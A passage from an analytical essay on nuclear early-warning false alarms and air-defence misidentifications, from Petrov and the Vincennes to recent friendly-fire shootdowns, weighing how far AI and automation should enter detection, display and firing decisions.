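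The best-known account of how little time a president would have comes from one of these alarms. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, heard it from Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Brzezinski's assistant, William Odom, rang him at three in the morning and reported some 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and was a minute from ringing Carter when Odom called to say that other systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. Odom described monitoring the June conference as "eerie" in a note, which gives the later date some support.

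### Petrov's alarm, September 1983

The evidence for the Soviet case is weaker because it consists mainly of the officer's later account and outsiders' technical reconstruction. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow where staff checked warnings from a new satellite system. A siren sounded and a panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH". According to *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), the system rated the report as highly reliable, and the panel changed to "MISSILE ATTACK" after the system reported more launches. It reported five launches in total.

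Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) calculated in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the satellite, the sun and an American missile base in Montana were in line at that moment. They think high clouds over the base reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. Soviet engineers had chosen the satellite's shallow viewing angle to reduce background light, but around the equinox it could have the opposite effect.

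The satellites were supposed to give Soviet leaders about 30 minutes' warning, compared with 15 from radar. Petrov reported a false alarm to his commanders because he had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack and had no confirmation from radar. The number of missiles was a better reason than the lack of confirmation, because radars that detect missiles 15 minutes before impact would have shown nothing for the first 15 minutes of a real attack. Chatham House adds that Petrov knew from experience how patchy the system was, so he was in effect estimating that its false-alarm rate was high.

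Petrov's reasoning would have failed if the clouds had produced 200 reflections instead of five, or if the United States had begun an attack with a handful of missiles aimed at Soviet leaders. He was right that the warning that night was false, but a standing rule to disregard warnings of small attacks would be a poor one, since an enemy could exploit it.

It is uncertain how close this came to war. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes Petrov as deciding not to alert his superiors. Forden and colleagues, however, think the warnings may have gone to them automatically, and that the General Staff was calling him for information. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, told Korducki that nobody would have launched because of this alarm. He said several higher command centres would have examined it. At most, the leadership would have issued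 a preliminary command, which allows a launch order to be transmitted, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. On this view, Petrov was brave and correct, and was one of several checks.

The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit to get a second view of the American bases. Both satellites used infrared, so a fault in that technology could still affect them together. But the sun could not line up with both at once, so the previous year's error would not have occurred in both.

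### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar near Olenegorsk, in the far north-west, detected a four-stage rocket rising off the Norwegian coast. Its height and range looked like those of a submarine-launched American Trident missile. The rocket was carrying research instruments to study the northern lights. *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2022) explains that Norway had announced the launch about a month earlier, but the radar crew did not know.

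Petrov's rule about numbers did not help here, because Russian planners feared that an American attack might begin with a single missile, exploded at high altitude to blind the warning radars. According to the former Russian diplomat Nikolai Sokov, quoted in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), the computers classified the rocket as a combat missile, and the alert automatically reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase.

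The check that worked was to keep tracking the rocket on radar until officers could see that it was heading towards Spitsbergen, in the Arctic, and away from Russia. Sokov says this took minutes, while witnesses cited by a Russian newspaper said the crisis lasted about half an hour. The check depended on the rocket's path. If the scientists had needed to fire it eastwards, the crew would have had less time and would have had to wait longer for reassurance. Fairly good relations with the United States also helped.

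Yeltsin said publicly that he had used the nuclear briefcase for the first time and followed the rocket's path with his generals. A former CIA official called this the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Podvig rates the danger at three out of ten. He thinks the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin that day, and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. The Russian government had reasons to exaggerate, since its war in Chechnya was going badly and publicity about the briefcase was a reminder to the West that Russia still had nuclear weapons. Podvig's scepticism about the risk of a launch is persuasive, because the Russian system was not designed to respond to a single missile. The people at the radar had not received a notice that would have settled the matter in seconds.

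### Who would launch on warning today

US war plans have included an option to launch under attack since the late 1970s, and the country keeps its land-based missiles ready for almost immediate use. The president does not have to use this option. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of the policy, argued that adopting it had weakened an older safeguard, confirming that an attack was in progress or had already happened.

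Podvig said in 2020 that Russia's standard procedure was still to wait for nuclear explosions on its territory before retaliating. Russia's November 2024 doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons once it has reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way. The two are compatible, since a doctrine can permit more than standard procedure includes, but an American planner cannot safely assume that Russia would wait.

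China reveals much less about its procedures. The Pentagon believes China is moving towards what Chinese strategists call an "early warning counterstrike", a launch after sensors report an attack and before the warheads land. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but a launch based on a false alarm would unintentionally break that promise. Its warning system is also newer than the other two, and new systems in both the Soviet Union and the United States produced errors that nobody had foreseen.

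### What AI would change in a warning centre

Early-warning systems already use software to detect and track possible launches. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how the American system processes, verifies and presents this information. If software had completed the assessment of November 1979 in two minutes instead of six or eight, for example, leaders would have had at least four more minutes to wait for radar.

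Software could also search for harmless explanations. It could calculate whether the sun, a cloud and a satellite are in line, compare a radar contact with the catalogue of old rocket parts falling out of orbit, and check every notice of a planned launch. This might have resolved the alarms of 1983 and 1995 sooner. Much of it needs only ordinary programming and a reliable supply of data.

Recognising a real attack is much harder for a system that learns from examples, because there are no examples of one. Developers have thousands of recorded false alarms, along with test launches and simulated attacks. A system trained on simulations might have assigned a higher probability to an attack on 9 November 1979 than on any other night, because the screens were showing a simulated attack. The officers rejected the data for a reason unrelated to how realistic they looked.

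Proving such a system safe would also take decades. To be 95% confident that it wrongly confirms fewer than one false alarm in 1,000, testers would need to see it handle about 3,000 independent false alarms without a mistake. At the 1979 rate of 78 possible threats a year, collecting that many would take 38 years, during which the sensors and software would change. Testers could use artificial alarms instead, but these would cover only the kinds of fault they had thought of, and few people before 1983 would have thought of the clouds that caused that year's false alarm.

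Combining sensor data, often called fusion, can undermine the independence that makes a second sensor useful. If one AI model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, a flaw in the model could affect both. In the opening calculation, a shared fault reduced the value of confirmation from 48% to 0.9%. In June 1980 the duty officers could see that the sensor readings disagreed with the computer's totals because both appeared on the same boards. A single confidence score would have hidden the disagreement. It is safer to keep at least one route from sensor to officer that does not pass through the model.

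AI can also change what leaders expect before any warning arrives. Keating describes an incident, reported by CNN in September 2026, in which AI gave the American military false intelligence about a Chinese ship during the war with Iran. Even if such a report never reaches a nuclear warning centre, it could persuade leaders that an attack is more likely. Their expectations would then move from the table's ordinary-year column towards its crisis column, and the next false alarm would look more believable. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that AI could speed up escalation and give decision-makers more information than they can absorb.

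Scharre and Depp's *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) returns to their earlier view that AI in the nuclear chain of command offers opportunities as well as risks. That seems right for attack warning, provided governments examine each use separately. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) says AI integration has begun without adequate safeguards and calls for every nuclear-armed country to review its systems with AI in mind.

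### The case for an automatic response

In 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed an automated system that would use AI to detect an attack and direct the response according to decisions the president had made in advance. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were reducing the time between detection and impact so much that a president might be unable to decide at all. An enemy who noticed this, they argued, could be tempted to strike first and kill the leadership.

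The argument has force because a president who has three minutes, has just woken up and must rely on an adviser's summary may not be exercising much judgement, and choices made calmly beforehand could be better. A threat can also deter better if the enemy knows that nobody will lose their nerve. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, which helps explain why a government might want such a system even if it knew the dangers.

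The most serious objection to automatic launch is the low base rate of real attacks. With the figures used earlier, a system that fired on one sensor's warning would start a nuclear war by mistake about once a year. If it required an independent second sensor, it would do so about once in 1,000 years, as often as real attacks would occur, and the chance of a mistaken launch over 50 years would be about 5%. If the sensors shared a fault, a mistaken launch within 50 years would be almost certain. Better sensors would improve these numbers, but nobody could measure their error rates well enough to justify relying on them. The threat is believable because nobody can call off the response, but this also means that nobody could stop a response triggered by a faulty chip.

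Critics can also reply that a short decision time is dangerous mainly for a country that has to respond within it. Submarines at sea can retaliate hours or days later. Lowther and McGiffin's worry remains, because submarines need orders and the people entitled to give them may be dead. A government could delegate that authority to officers in several protected places. One of them might act wrongly, but a person could still ask questions before giving the order.

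The Soviet Union also feared losing its leaders, and in the 1980s it built a system called Perimeter. It was not fully automatic. According to the National Security Archive, it would operate only under specified conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. A few officers in a deep bunker could then launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles in their silos. Waiting for explosions rules out most of the false alarms in this section, because sunlight and faulty chips cannot cause a nuclear explosion. The officers, possibly with nobody left to call, would still have to work out whether the explosions were an attack or an accident, and whether their leaders were dead or a communications line had failed.

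## Identifying an aircraft or missile before firing

An air-defence crew usually knows that something is there, whereas officers in a nuclear warning centre mostly have to decide whether anything is coming. The crew has to identify the object before it gets too close. Since they cannot see it, they have to rely on indirect clues, each of which can mislead.

### Five clues

Most systems first check how an object is moving. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) describes how the radar measures the object's path and speed, and the software compares them with the zones where the battery may fire and the routes of civil and friendly aircraft. Many systems also use identification friend or foe (IFF), in which they send a coded radio signal and a transponder on the aircraft replies automatically. The crew can then try calling the pilot, and may have receivers that pick up the aircraft's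 own radar.

Transponder replies differ in how reliably they identify an aircraft. In Mode 3, which both civil and military aircraft can use, the aircraft sends a four-digit number assigned by air traffic control. Mode 2 carries a military number. Mode 4 is encrypted, so a correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly. Failure to reply is poor evidence that it is hostile, because airliners do not have Mode 4 and military sets break down. The US Department of Defense's inquiry into the *Vincennes* concluded that no IFF code except Mode 4 should settle the decision to fire.

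| Clue | How a harmless aircraft can look hostile | How an attacker can look harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder reply | Its set fails, or the crew reads another aircraft's reply | It sends a civil code |
| Flight path | It leaves late, strays from the middle of its corridor or descends to land | It flies along a civil corridor |
| Speed and height | A climbing airliner can match a fighter on patrol | It copies an airliner |
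| Radio calls | The pilot is busy, or does not realise who the call is for | Its pilot gives a false answer |
| Electronic emissions | The receivers miss its weather radar | Its pilot keeps the radar off |

A clue is useful only if attackers show it more often than harmless aircraft do. Suppose nine out of ten attackers ignore a radio call, but so do eight out of ten airliners that have just taken off. Silence then multiplies the odds of an attack by only 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125. If the odds were 1 to 10 before the call, they are now 1.125 to 10.

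Crews can also mistake an innocent fact for evidence of a threat. The captain of the *Vincennes* said he fired partly because the airliner was heading straight towards his ship. But the ship had moved to within a mile of the centreline of a civil air corridor, so any airliner following the corridor would have flown almost straight at it.

### USS *Vincennes*, 3 July 1988

The crew of the *Vincennes* had good reason to expect an attack. Intelligence officers had warned of one over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used. The ship was already fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air 655 took off from there, 27 minutes after the nearest scheduled departure. Ships were under standing guidance to label every track that began in Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

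Investigators reconstructed the next seven minutes from the ship's recordings and the crew's testimony. Times are in UTC and distances in nautical miles.

| Time | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew did or believed |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, 900 feet, civil code 6760 | An operator applies the "assumed enemy" label |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reads the military code 1100 and announces a possible F-14 |
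| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship reports an F-14 to its superiors; an officer calls out that it may be an airliner, and the captain raises a hand in acknowledgement |
| 06:52 | 22 miles, 9,200 feet | The captain, who had planned to fire at 20 miles, waits |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Late in this minute, reports of a descent reach the captain |
| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, 12,400 feet | The captain turns the firing key |
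| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

The code 1100 probably came from a different aircraft. The operator had aimed the interrogator at the airfield and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away from the airfield. A military aircraft on the ground could have replied, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The ship's main computer, which matched each reply to a track, held only the civil code throughout. Two devices in the same room showed different codes, and the crew believed the one that fitted the attack they were expecting.

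The false reports of a descent are harder to explain. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress unconsciously make new information fit what they already believe. The investigators also offered a simpler possibility, that an operator had confused range with altitude or had called out ranges that others heard as altitudes. The reports fit this explanation well because they described a fall of 1,000 feet per mile, which is what listeners would infer if they heard ranges of "12, 11, 10" miles as thousands of feet. At 12 miles the aircraft was at about 12,400 feet, so nobody would have noticed a jump when the confusion began. This does not prove that the confusion happened, but if it did, belief in an attack was only part of the cause.

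One supervisor later remembered seeing the aircraft at 7,800 feet. It passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

People on the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, interpreted the same aircraft differently. Two of the frigate's crew said they had judged it to be an Iranian pilgrimage flight and told their tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing this. The captain also judged it no threat, partly because it would not pass close to the *Sides* and was not emitting fighter radar signals.

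The crew of the *Vincennes* tried to warn the airliner. They addressed some calls, on a military frequency, to an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian F-14". Their calls on the civil emergency frequency were to an "unidentified aircraft" and gave its course, speed and altitude. The investigators thought the pilots were probably too busy talking to controllers after take-off to monitor the emergency frequency. The crew took the pilots' silence as another sign of an attack.

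### Two Patriot shootings, 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 board of inquiry report, an American Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Tornado's descent matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, so the symbol on the screen showed the battery's crew a missile coming straight for them.

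The battery's crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) interrogation and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery had also not loaded the codes for another IFF mode that might have identified the aircraft. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

The board found that the system's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from around the world and were too broad for the threat from Iraq. Training had taught the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. Part of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the air traffic. The board thought that if the crew had held fire a little longer, the software would probably have reclassified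 the track as the Tornado's path changed.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 because of the false missile track and the misunderstood "ready" order. Narrower criteria for classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile might have saved the Tornado, but they would not have prevented this death, because the software had not misclassified a real aircraft.

A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Iraq made nine ballistic-missile attacks during the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot batteries therefore had to avoid firing on more than 4,500 friendly flights for every missile attack they had to stop. The review also found that encrypted IFF had performed poorly and that Patriot crews could not see enough of the data from other sensors.

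### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, 8 January 2020

Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours before this flight left Tehran for Kyiv, and its commanders expected the United States to retaliate. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who led the aerospace force of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, later said that air-defence units had received warnings of cruise missiles. Iran had not closed its airspace to civilian flights.

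The unit near Tehran used a Tor-M1, one of the systems in Bode and Watts's study. Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board found that the crew had not realigned the launcher with north after moving it. Every direction on its display was therefore wrong by about 105 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from the airport, which was south-east of the unit, but the screen showed it approaching from the south-west, the direction from which the crew might expect a missile.

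The board's timeline, in Tehran time, is very short:

- 06:12: The Boeing 737 takes off, about an hour late.
- 06:13:56: The operator notices a target.
- 06:14:21: The operator tries to report it, but the message does not reach the coordination centre.
- 06:14:41: The operator fires without an answer, although the rules required permission.
- 06:15:11: The track is still moving, and the operator fires again.

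The operator fired only 20 seconds after trying to report the target, and all 176 people on board the airliner died. An officer at the centre might have asked where the target had come from, or noticed that an airliner had just taken off.

The evidence for this account is weaker than for the *Vincennes* because Iran was investigating its own armed forces and published little of the underlying data. A Canadian government forensic team criticised those gaps in 2021. It found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack, and thought the operator had probably acted on mistaken assumptions. These findings support the view that the operator misidentified the aircraft, but do not independently confirm every step of the account.

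### The Red Sea in 2024 and the Gulf in 2026

In the best-documented recent case, several clues to an aircraft's identity failed together. On 22 December 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* was defending the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. Hours earlier, the carrier group had attacked the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, who responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the crew then mistook an American jet returning to the carrier for an anti-ship cruise missile and shot it down. Both aviators ejected safely.

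According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship fired two missiles within about a minute. The second missed another jet by one or two aircraft lengths, and the ship also targeted a third jet without firing.

The Navy's investigators found both faulty equipment and poor teamwork. The IFF on the cruiser *Gettysburg* had been failing intermittently, but the people on watch did not know it was not working. The data link that shared aircraft positions was also unreliable. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the warning aircraft overhead also had radar trouble. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had taken no part in planning that day's attack.

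People could still have prevented the shooting, but calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. The investigators judged the captain's decision wrong on the information available, but noted that the captain had a poor grasp of the situation and that the team could not help the captain regain it. Task & Purpose reports that the inquiry also mentioned physiological and psychological factors that may have made it harder for the watch team to understand what was happening. A tired team may miss a warning that the IFF has failed, but this team does not seem to have received a clear warning.

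Three days after the *Gettysburg* incident, an Azerbaijan Airlines jet crashed in Kazakhstan after being damaged near Grozny, in southern Russia. The crash killed 38 of the 67 people on board. President Vladimir Putin said in October 2025 that two Russian missiles fired at Ukrainian drones had exploded about ten metres from the aircraft. If so, a crew may have identified its targets correctly and still damaged an airliner, so crews need to check what else is near a target as well as what the target is.

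Much less is known about the cases in the Gulf in 2026. US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) says that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es on 2 March, during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six aviators survived, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* notes that Central Command did not say whether the weapons came from the ground or from other aircraft.

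On 4 December, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of what CENTCOM called "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. Slayton (2026) reported this preliminary finding in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* while the full investigation was continuing.

Neither statement describes what the people who fired saw or how software had labelled the target, so it is too early to count these incidents as evidence for or against automation. First accounts can also be badly wrong. In 1988 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral William Crowe, initially said the Iranian airliner had been diving and outside its corridor. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists both claims among those the inquiry contradicted.

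### Whether a machine would have identified the target better

The *Vincennes* incident is the best case for more automation. The investigators wrote that if the captain had relied only on information from the ship's command system, he might not have fired. A computer can keep reading an altitude correctly during a gunfight, even while the captain deals with a jammed gun. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues more generally that a human in the loop sometimes performs worse than no human, and gives ship self-defence at superhuman speed as an example.

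The argument is persuasive for an object that behaves unlike any harmless aircraft, such as a missile skimming the sea at twice the speed of sound. Identifying an airliner near a military airfield is much harder. The US Department of Defense inquiry describes one automatic rule on the *Vincennes* that could label an unknown aircraft "assumed enemy" only if it was flying above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots. The airliner was far from meeting those conditions. A person applied the label by following written guidance, and a computer programmed with the same guidance would have applied it faster.

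The two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much an accurate altitude would have mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely that this report alone had settled the decision, since the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered and came from an airfield that fighters used. If Crist was right, showing the captain the correct altitude might have saved 290 people, but by Crowe's reasoning the crew also needed a way to rule out an airliner.

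I think the record supports a limited use of automation, in which machines send measurements directly to the decision-maker. The record does not show that the ship's computer could have identified the airliner. Crowe pointed out that nobody had advertised Aegis, the ship's combat system, as able to identify an aircraft's type.

The Tornado case supports more checking only if the crew has another source of information to check against. The crew did question the software's classification by sending an IFF interrogation, and the missing reply appeared to confirm it. A second officer looking at the same symbol and missing reply would probably have agreed. A link to someone who knew where returning British aircraft were would have helped more. Narrower criteria in the software would have helped as well, so better automation could also have saved the Tornado. Hawley describes the causes of the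 Patriot shootings as a complex mix of human and machine failures, and the British findings support that.

Flight 752 does not clearly support either side of the argument. The system gave a false direction because people had set it up badly, and the operator then fired without the permission that should have been a second check. A more automated system using the same false direction could have made the same mistake. The rule requiring human approval did not help because the operator could break it.

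In several of these cases, somebody nearby had better information. People on the *Sides* recognised a civil flight, Tehran's controllers had cleared flight 752 to depart, and the *Truman*'s crew was expecting its jets to land. The crews about to fire could not get that information in time, did not ask for it or did not take it in. When an aircraft is slow, connecting the firing crew to such people may help more than a better classifier or another person at the same screen.

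Automation can also spread a mistake further, since a bad software rule can endanger aircraft near every battery that uses it, while an operator who misreads a number endangers only one aircraft. The Navy found that the *Gettysburg*'s IFF problem affected other ships, and TWZ reports that the Navy spent more than $55 million fixing Aegis deficiencies after the incident. But software faults, once found, are easier to correct everywhere than human errors, because each new crew has to learn not to mistake an expected attack for a real one.

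### How a small human role became normal

Lawyers and diplomats argue about how much a person must understand, but armed forces have been settling part of the question in practice. To see how, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts studied 28 air-defence systems used by at least 60 states. Eleven were short-range weapons, such as the Phalanx gun that protects ships, eleven defended larger areas, and six were designed to stop ballistic missiles.

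Bode and Watts used manufacturers' brochures, government publications, research reports, news articles and existing databases to describe each system's automated functions and how upgrades had changed them. Where they could, they also recorded how quickly the system could respond and how many targets it could track or attack at once. They then examined human–machine interaction in four systems involved in shooting down civil or military aircraft.

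Bode and Watts concluded that operators had moved from active control to passive supervision, and that their remaining tasks were "minimal but impossibly complex". A supervisor might have little to do for hours and then have to judge within seconds whether the software had made a mistake. Even when the rules require approval, an engagement can move so fast that the supervisor has only a brief chance to object. They argue that decades of this practice have created an unspoken norm that makes such a small role seem acceptable. Accidents led to some tactical changes but no fundamental reassessment of whether to keep adding automation.

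The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, wrote that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control. It reasoned that they worked within tight limits, targeted munitions rather than people and let a human override them. It is plausible that long use has made these systems seem normal, and their acceptance by critics of autonomous weapons is among the best evidence offered for that claim.

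It may also be reasonable to accept them, since a person can contribute little when a shell is seconds from landing. People may support an automatic response for that reason alone, and the catalogue cannot be used to tell whether they do or are acting out of habit. It records mainly what the systems can do, often from sellers' descriptions, and much of the technical detail is secret. Response time doesn't directly measure how carefully a crew checks a target when it has ten minutes. Bode and Watts also chose some systems because they had been involved in airline disasters, so their study cannot show how often human control fails.

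The four accident cases do not support the argument equally. On the *Vincennes*, people labelled the track, passed on the reports and decided to fire. Automation gave them more information than they could handle, but it did not reduce them to passive supervisors. Patriot is stronger evidence, because its crews had learned to trust software designed for fast missile attacks and used it in a sky full of friendly aircraft. Passive supervision is acceptable against a ballistic missile, but it became dangerous when the battery had to recognise a Tornado coming in to land.

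## Designing the display, the limits on use and the means to stop

An air-defence battery that has to stop ballistic missiles and spare a returning Tornado jet needs to divide the work between crew and software differently for each task. Designers and commanders settle most of this before anyone goes on watch, when they choose what the screen shows, whether the weapon waits for approval, what it may fire at and where, and how someone can stop it.

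In a UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) study of interfaces, Puscas takes three basic requirements from the engineering literature. Operators must be able to observe what the system is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it. Designers can easily meet the third requirement without the other two, because a halt key is easier to build than a display that helps the operator know when to press it.

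### Measurements beside the label

Much of the case for showing raw measurements comes from research that the US Navy began after the *Vincennes* shooting. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that experienced officers using the displays of the time mixed up track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and sometimes kept their first assessment of a threat whatever they learned later.

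The researchers then built a prototype that relied less on the officers' memory. An arrow showed whether each aircraft was climbing, level or descending, much as Admiral Crowe had suggested. A side view showed the aircraft's past path relative to the range of the ship's weapons and the range of the aircraft's own weapons.

Eight expert teams each ran two simulated missions with an early version of the prototype and two without it. With it, they picked out more of the important tracks in the early and middle parts of a mission and were more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats. The researchers could not test the parts of the display separately. The measured gains were in spotting and countering threats, but the evidence that the display would prevent mistaken shootings came from officers, who rated it highly for that purpose.

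One panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, what was unknown, and what an officer had to assume to accept it. Treating an aircraft as a threat might mean assuming that it was armed, which a friendly aircraft could go and check. Officers valued this panel when the data conflicted and they had time, but they looked at the quicker, more visual panels more often. A crew in a hurry will probably not read a long list, so the display should put the strongest fact against the assessment next to its label.

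Liebhaber and Feher's *Air Threat Assessment* gives a further reason to display contrary facts prominently. The Navy air-defence personnel they studied knew of 18 clues to an aircraft's intentions but typically used between six and 13. The personnel formed an idea of what the aircraft was and compared the data with it. When data did not fit, they offered an explanation about 36% of the time, and the researchers found no evidence that anyone switched to a different idea.

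Liebhaber and Feher therefore proposed a display with the raw values in a central column. Bars on the left show how much each value raises the threat rating, and bars on the right show how much each value lowers it. An officer who has already decided that an aircraft is a fighter can still see that its climb is evidence against an attack.

The software behind the bars copies the weight that officers give to each clue. Its ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced personnel, but experts can share a mistake. They gave the most weight to where an aircraft came from, a clue that helped mislead the crew of the *Vincennes* about an airliner that had taken off from an airfield fighters also used.

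### Uncertainty and old data

Some designers have proposed showing a probability, such as 87% that an object is a legitimate target. Puscas asks whether 87% is enough to fire and what the other 13% means. The number may also be wrong for the place. Suppose developers tested the software on equal numbers of attackers and harmless aircraft, and 87% was correct there. The evidence behind the score then multiplies the odds of an attack by 87 ÷ 13, or about 6.7. Next to a civil corridor where only one unidentified aircraft in 20 is an attacker, the odds begin at 1 to 19 and rise to 6.7 to 19:

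6.7 ÷ (6.7 + 19) ≈ 26%

The screen would still show 87%.

Air-defence officers told Liebhaber and Feher that numbers made threat ratings look more precise than they were, and that they preferred "high", "medium" and "low". Words avoid false precision, but an operator who sees "high" cannot tell whether the software has allowed for the corridor. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on people working with robot swarms in emergencies, recommends showing conflicting data and the limits of the model's confidence instead of a single score or colour. I think this is the better approach for a weapon too, because "no coded reply" beside "climbing, civil code" shows the crew a conflict they can check.

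The display also needs to show how old the information about each item is. Morrison and colleagues' prototype showed the age of each alert because officers cared about that more than the clock time. The acceptable age depends on the object. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second moves 7.5 km in 30 seconds. For a building, the important date is the last time someone checked what it was used for, and a new satellite image does not change that date until an analyst has looked at it.

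### Explanations that persuade without informing

Explanations can make people more willing to rely on software, whether or not it is right. Puscas warns that they can also reinforce a wrong picture of how the system works, overwhelm people with detail, persuade them when they ought to check further, and add to their workload during combat. Puscas considers a live display of what a machine is doing arguably more useful in combat than an explanation, which accounts for what it has already done.

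An explanation is useful to the operator if they can check it against something else. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) includes a mock-up of a submarine's periscope screen. The software cannot determine whether a vessel is military or civilian, so it displays a warning that it needs the operator's help. A heatmap over the picture shows that a harpoon pushed the result towards "military". The operator can see that the harpoon is on a fishing boat and recognise the error. If the screen had shown only the words "weapon on deck", the explanation would have made the same error more convincing.

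Designers must also decide whether to show the software's reasons all the time. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes showing controllers the software's planned actions, such as flight paths and instructions awaiting review, and giving its reasoning only on request. This saves attention during routine work. A weapons crew also needs to see planned actions, but people seldom ask for the reasons behind a label they already believe. It would be safer to show one line of reasons by default and keep the rest a click away.

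A simple screen can mislead operators. US policy asks for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, but Puscas reports that many specialists think good design can hide a system's complexity without reducing it. For example, if a battery has three modes that behave differently, leaving the mode off the display simplifies the screen but makes the battery harder to supervise.

### Consent or veto

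The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main American directive on the subject, requires the interface to show clearly what the operator must do and what the system will do. For an air-defence crew, the display could label each track with a line such as "fires only if you approve" or "fires in 20 seconds unless you halt it".

The line between the two arrangements matters most where one battery uses both. Puscas cites driving studies in which crashes happened near the boundary between partial and high automation, because drivers thought the car was handling more than it was. People also work worse when their role is unclear. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), based on workshops where people designed screens for checking AI-graded exams, links uncertainty about the role to feelings of uselessness and overload. It also suggests showing people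 the effect of their interventions, such as how many AI errors they have caught.

Consent and veto lead to different results only when the person reaches no decision in time. Firing by default then does less harm than holding fire only if

p × M > (1 − p) × W

Here p is the chance that an unresolved track is an attacker, M is the harm done by a missed attack, and W is the harm done by shooting down a harmless aircraft. If a missed attack would kill 50 people and an airliner carries 200, p has to be above 80%. An object skimming the sea at twice the speed of sound would almost certainly exceed that threshold, but the aircraft near the corridor, at 26%, would not.

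A veto is also of little use if operators have too little time to use it. Puscas writes that Patriot operators in 2003 had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, whereas the British inquiry reported that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. A radio warning takes 40 seconds, so only the inquiry's estimate leaves time to give one.

The main weakness of consent is that it can become a habit, as it reportedly did in Gaza. Adding a box marked "verified" is unlikely to help, since the word "Verify" made no difference to the students in Skitka's study. A better rule would require the person approving to enter a fact the software did not provide, such as civil air traffic control's answer or what a recent image shows. This takes time and a working connection, so it suits targets such as slow aircraft and buildings better than missiles.

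### A second person, and who judges first

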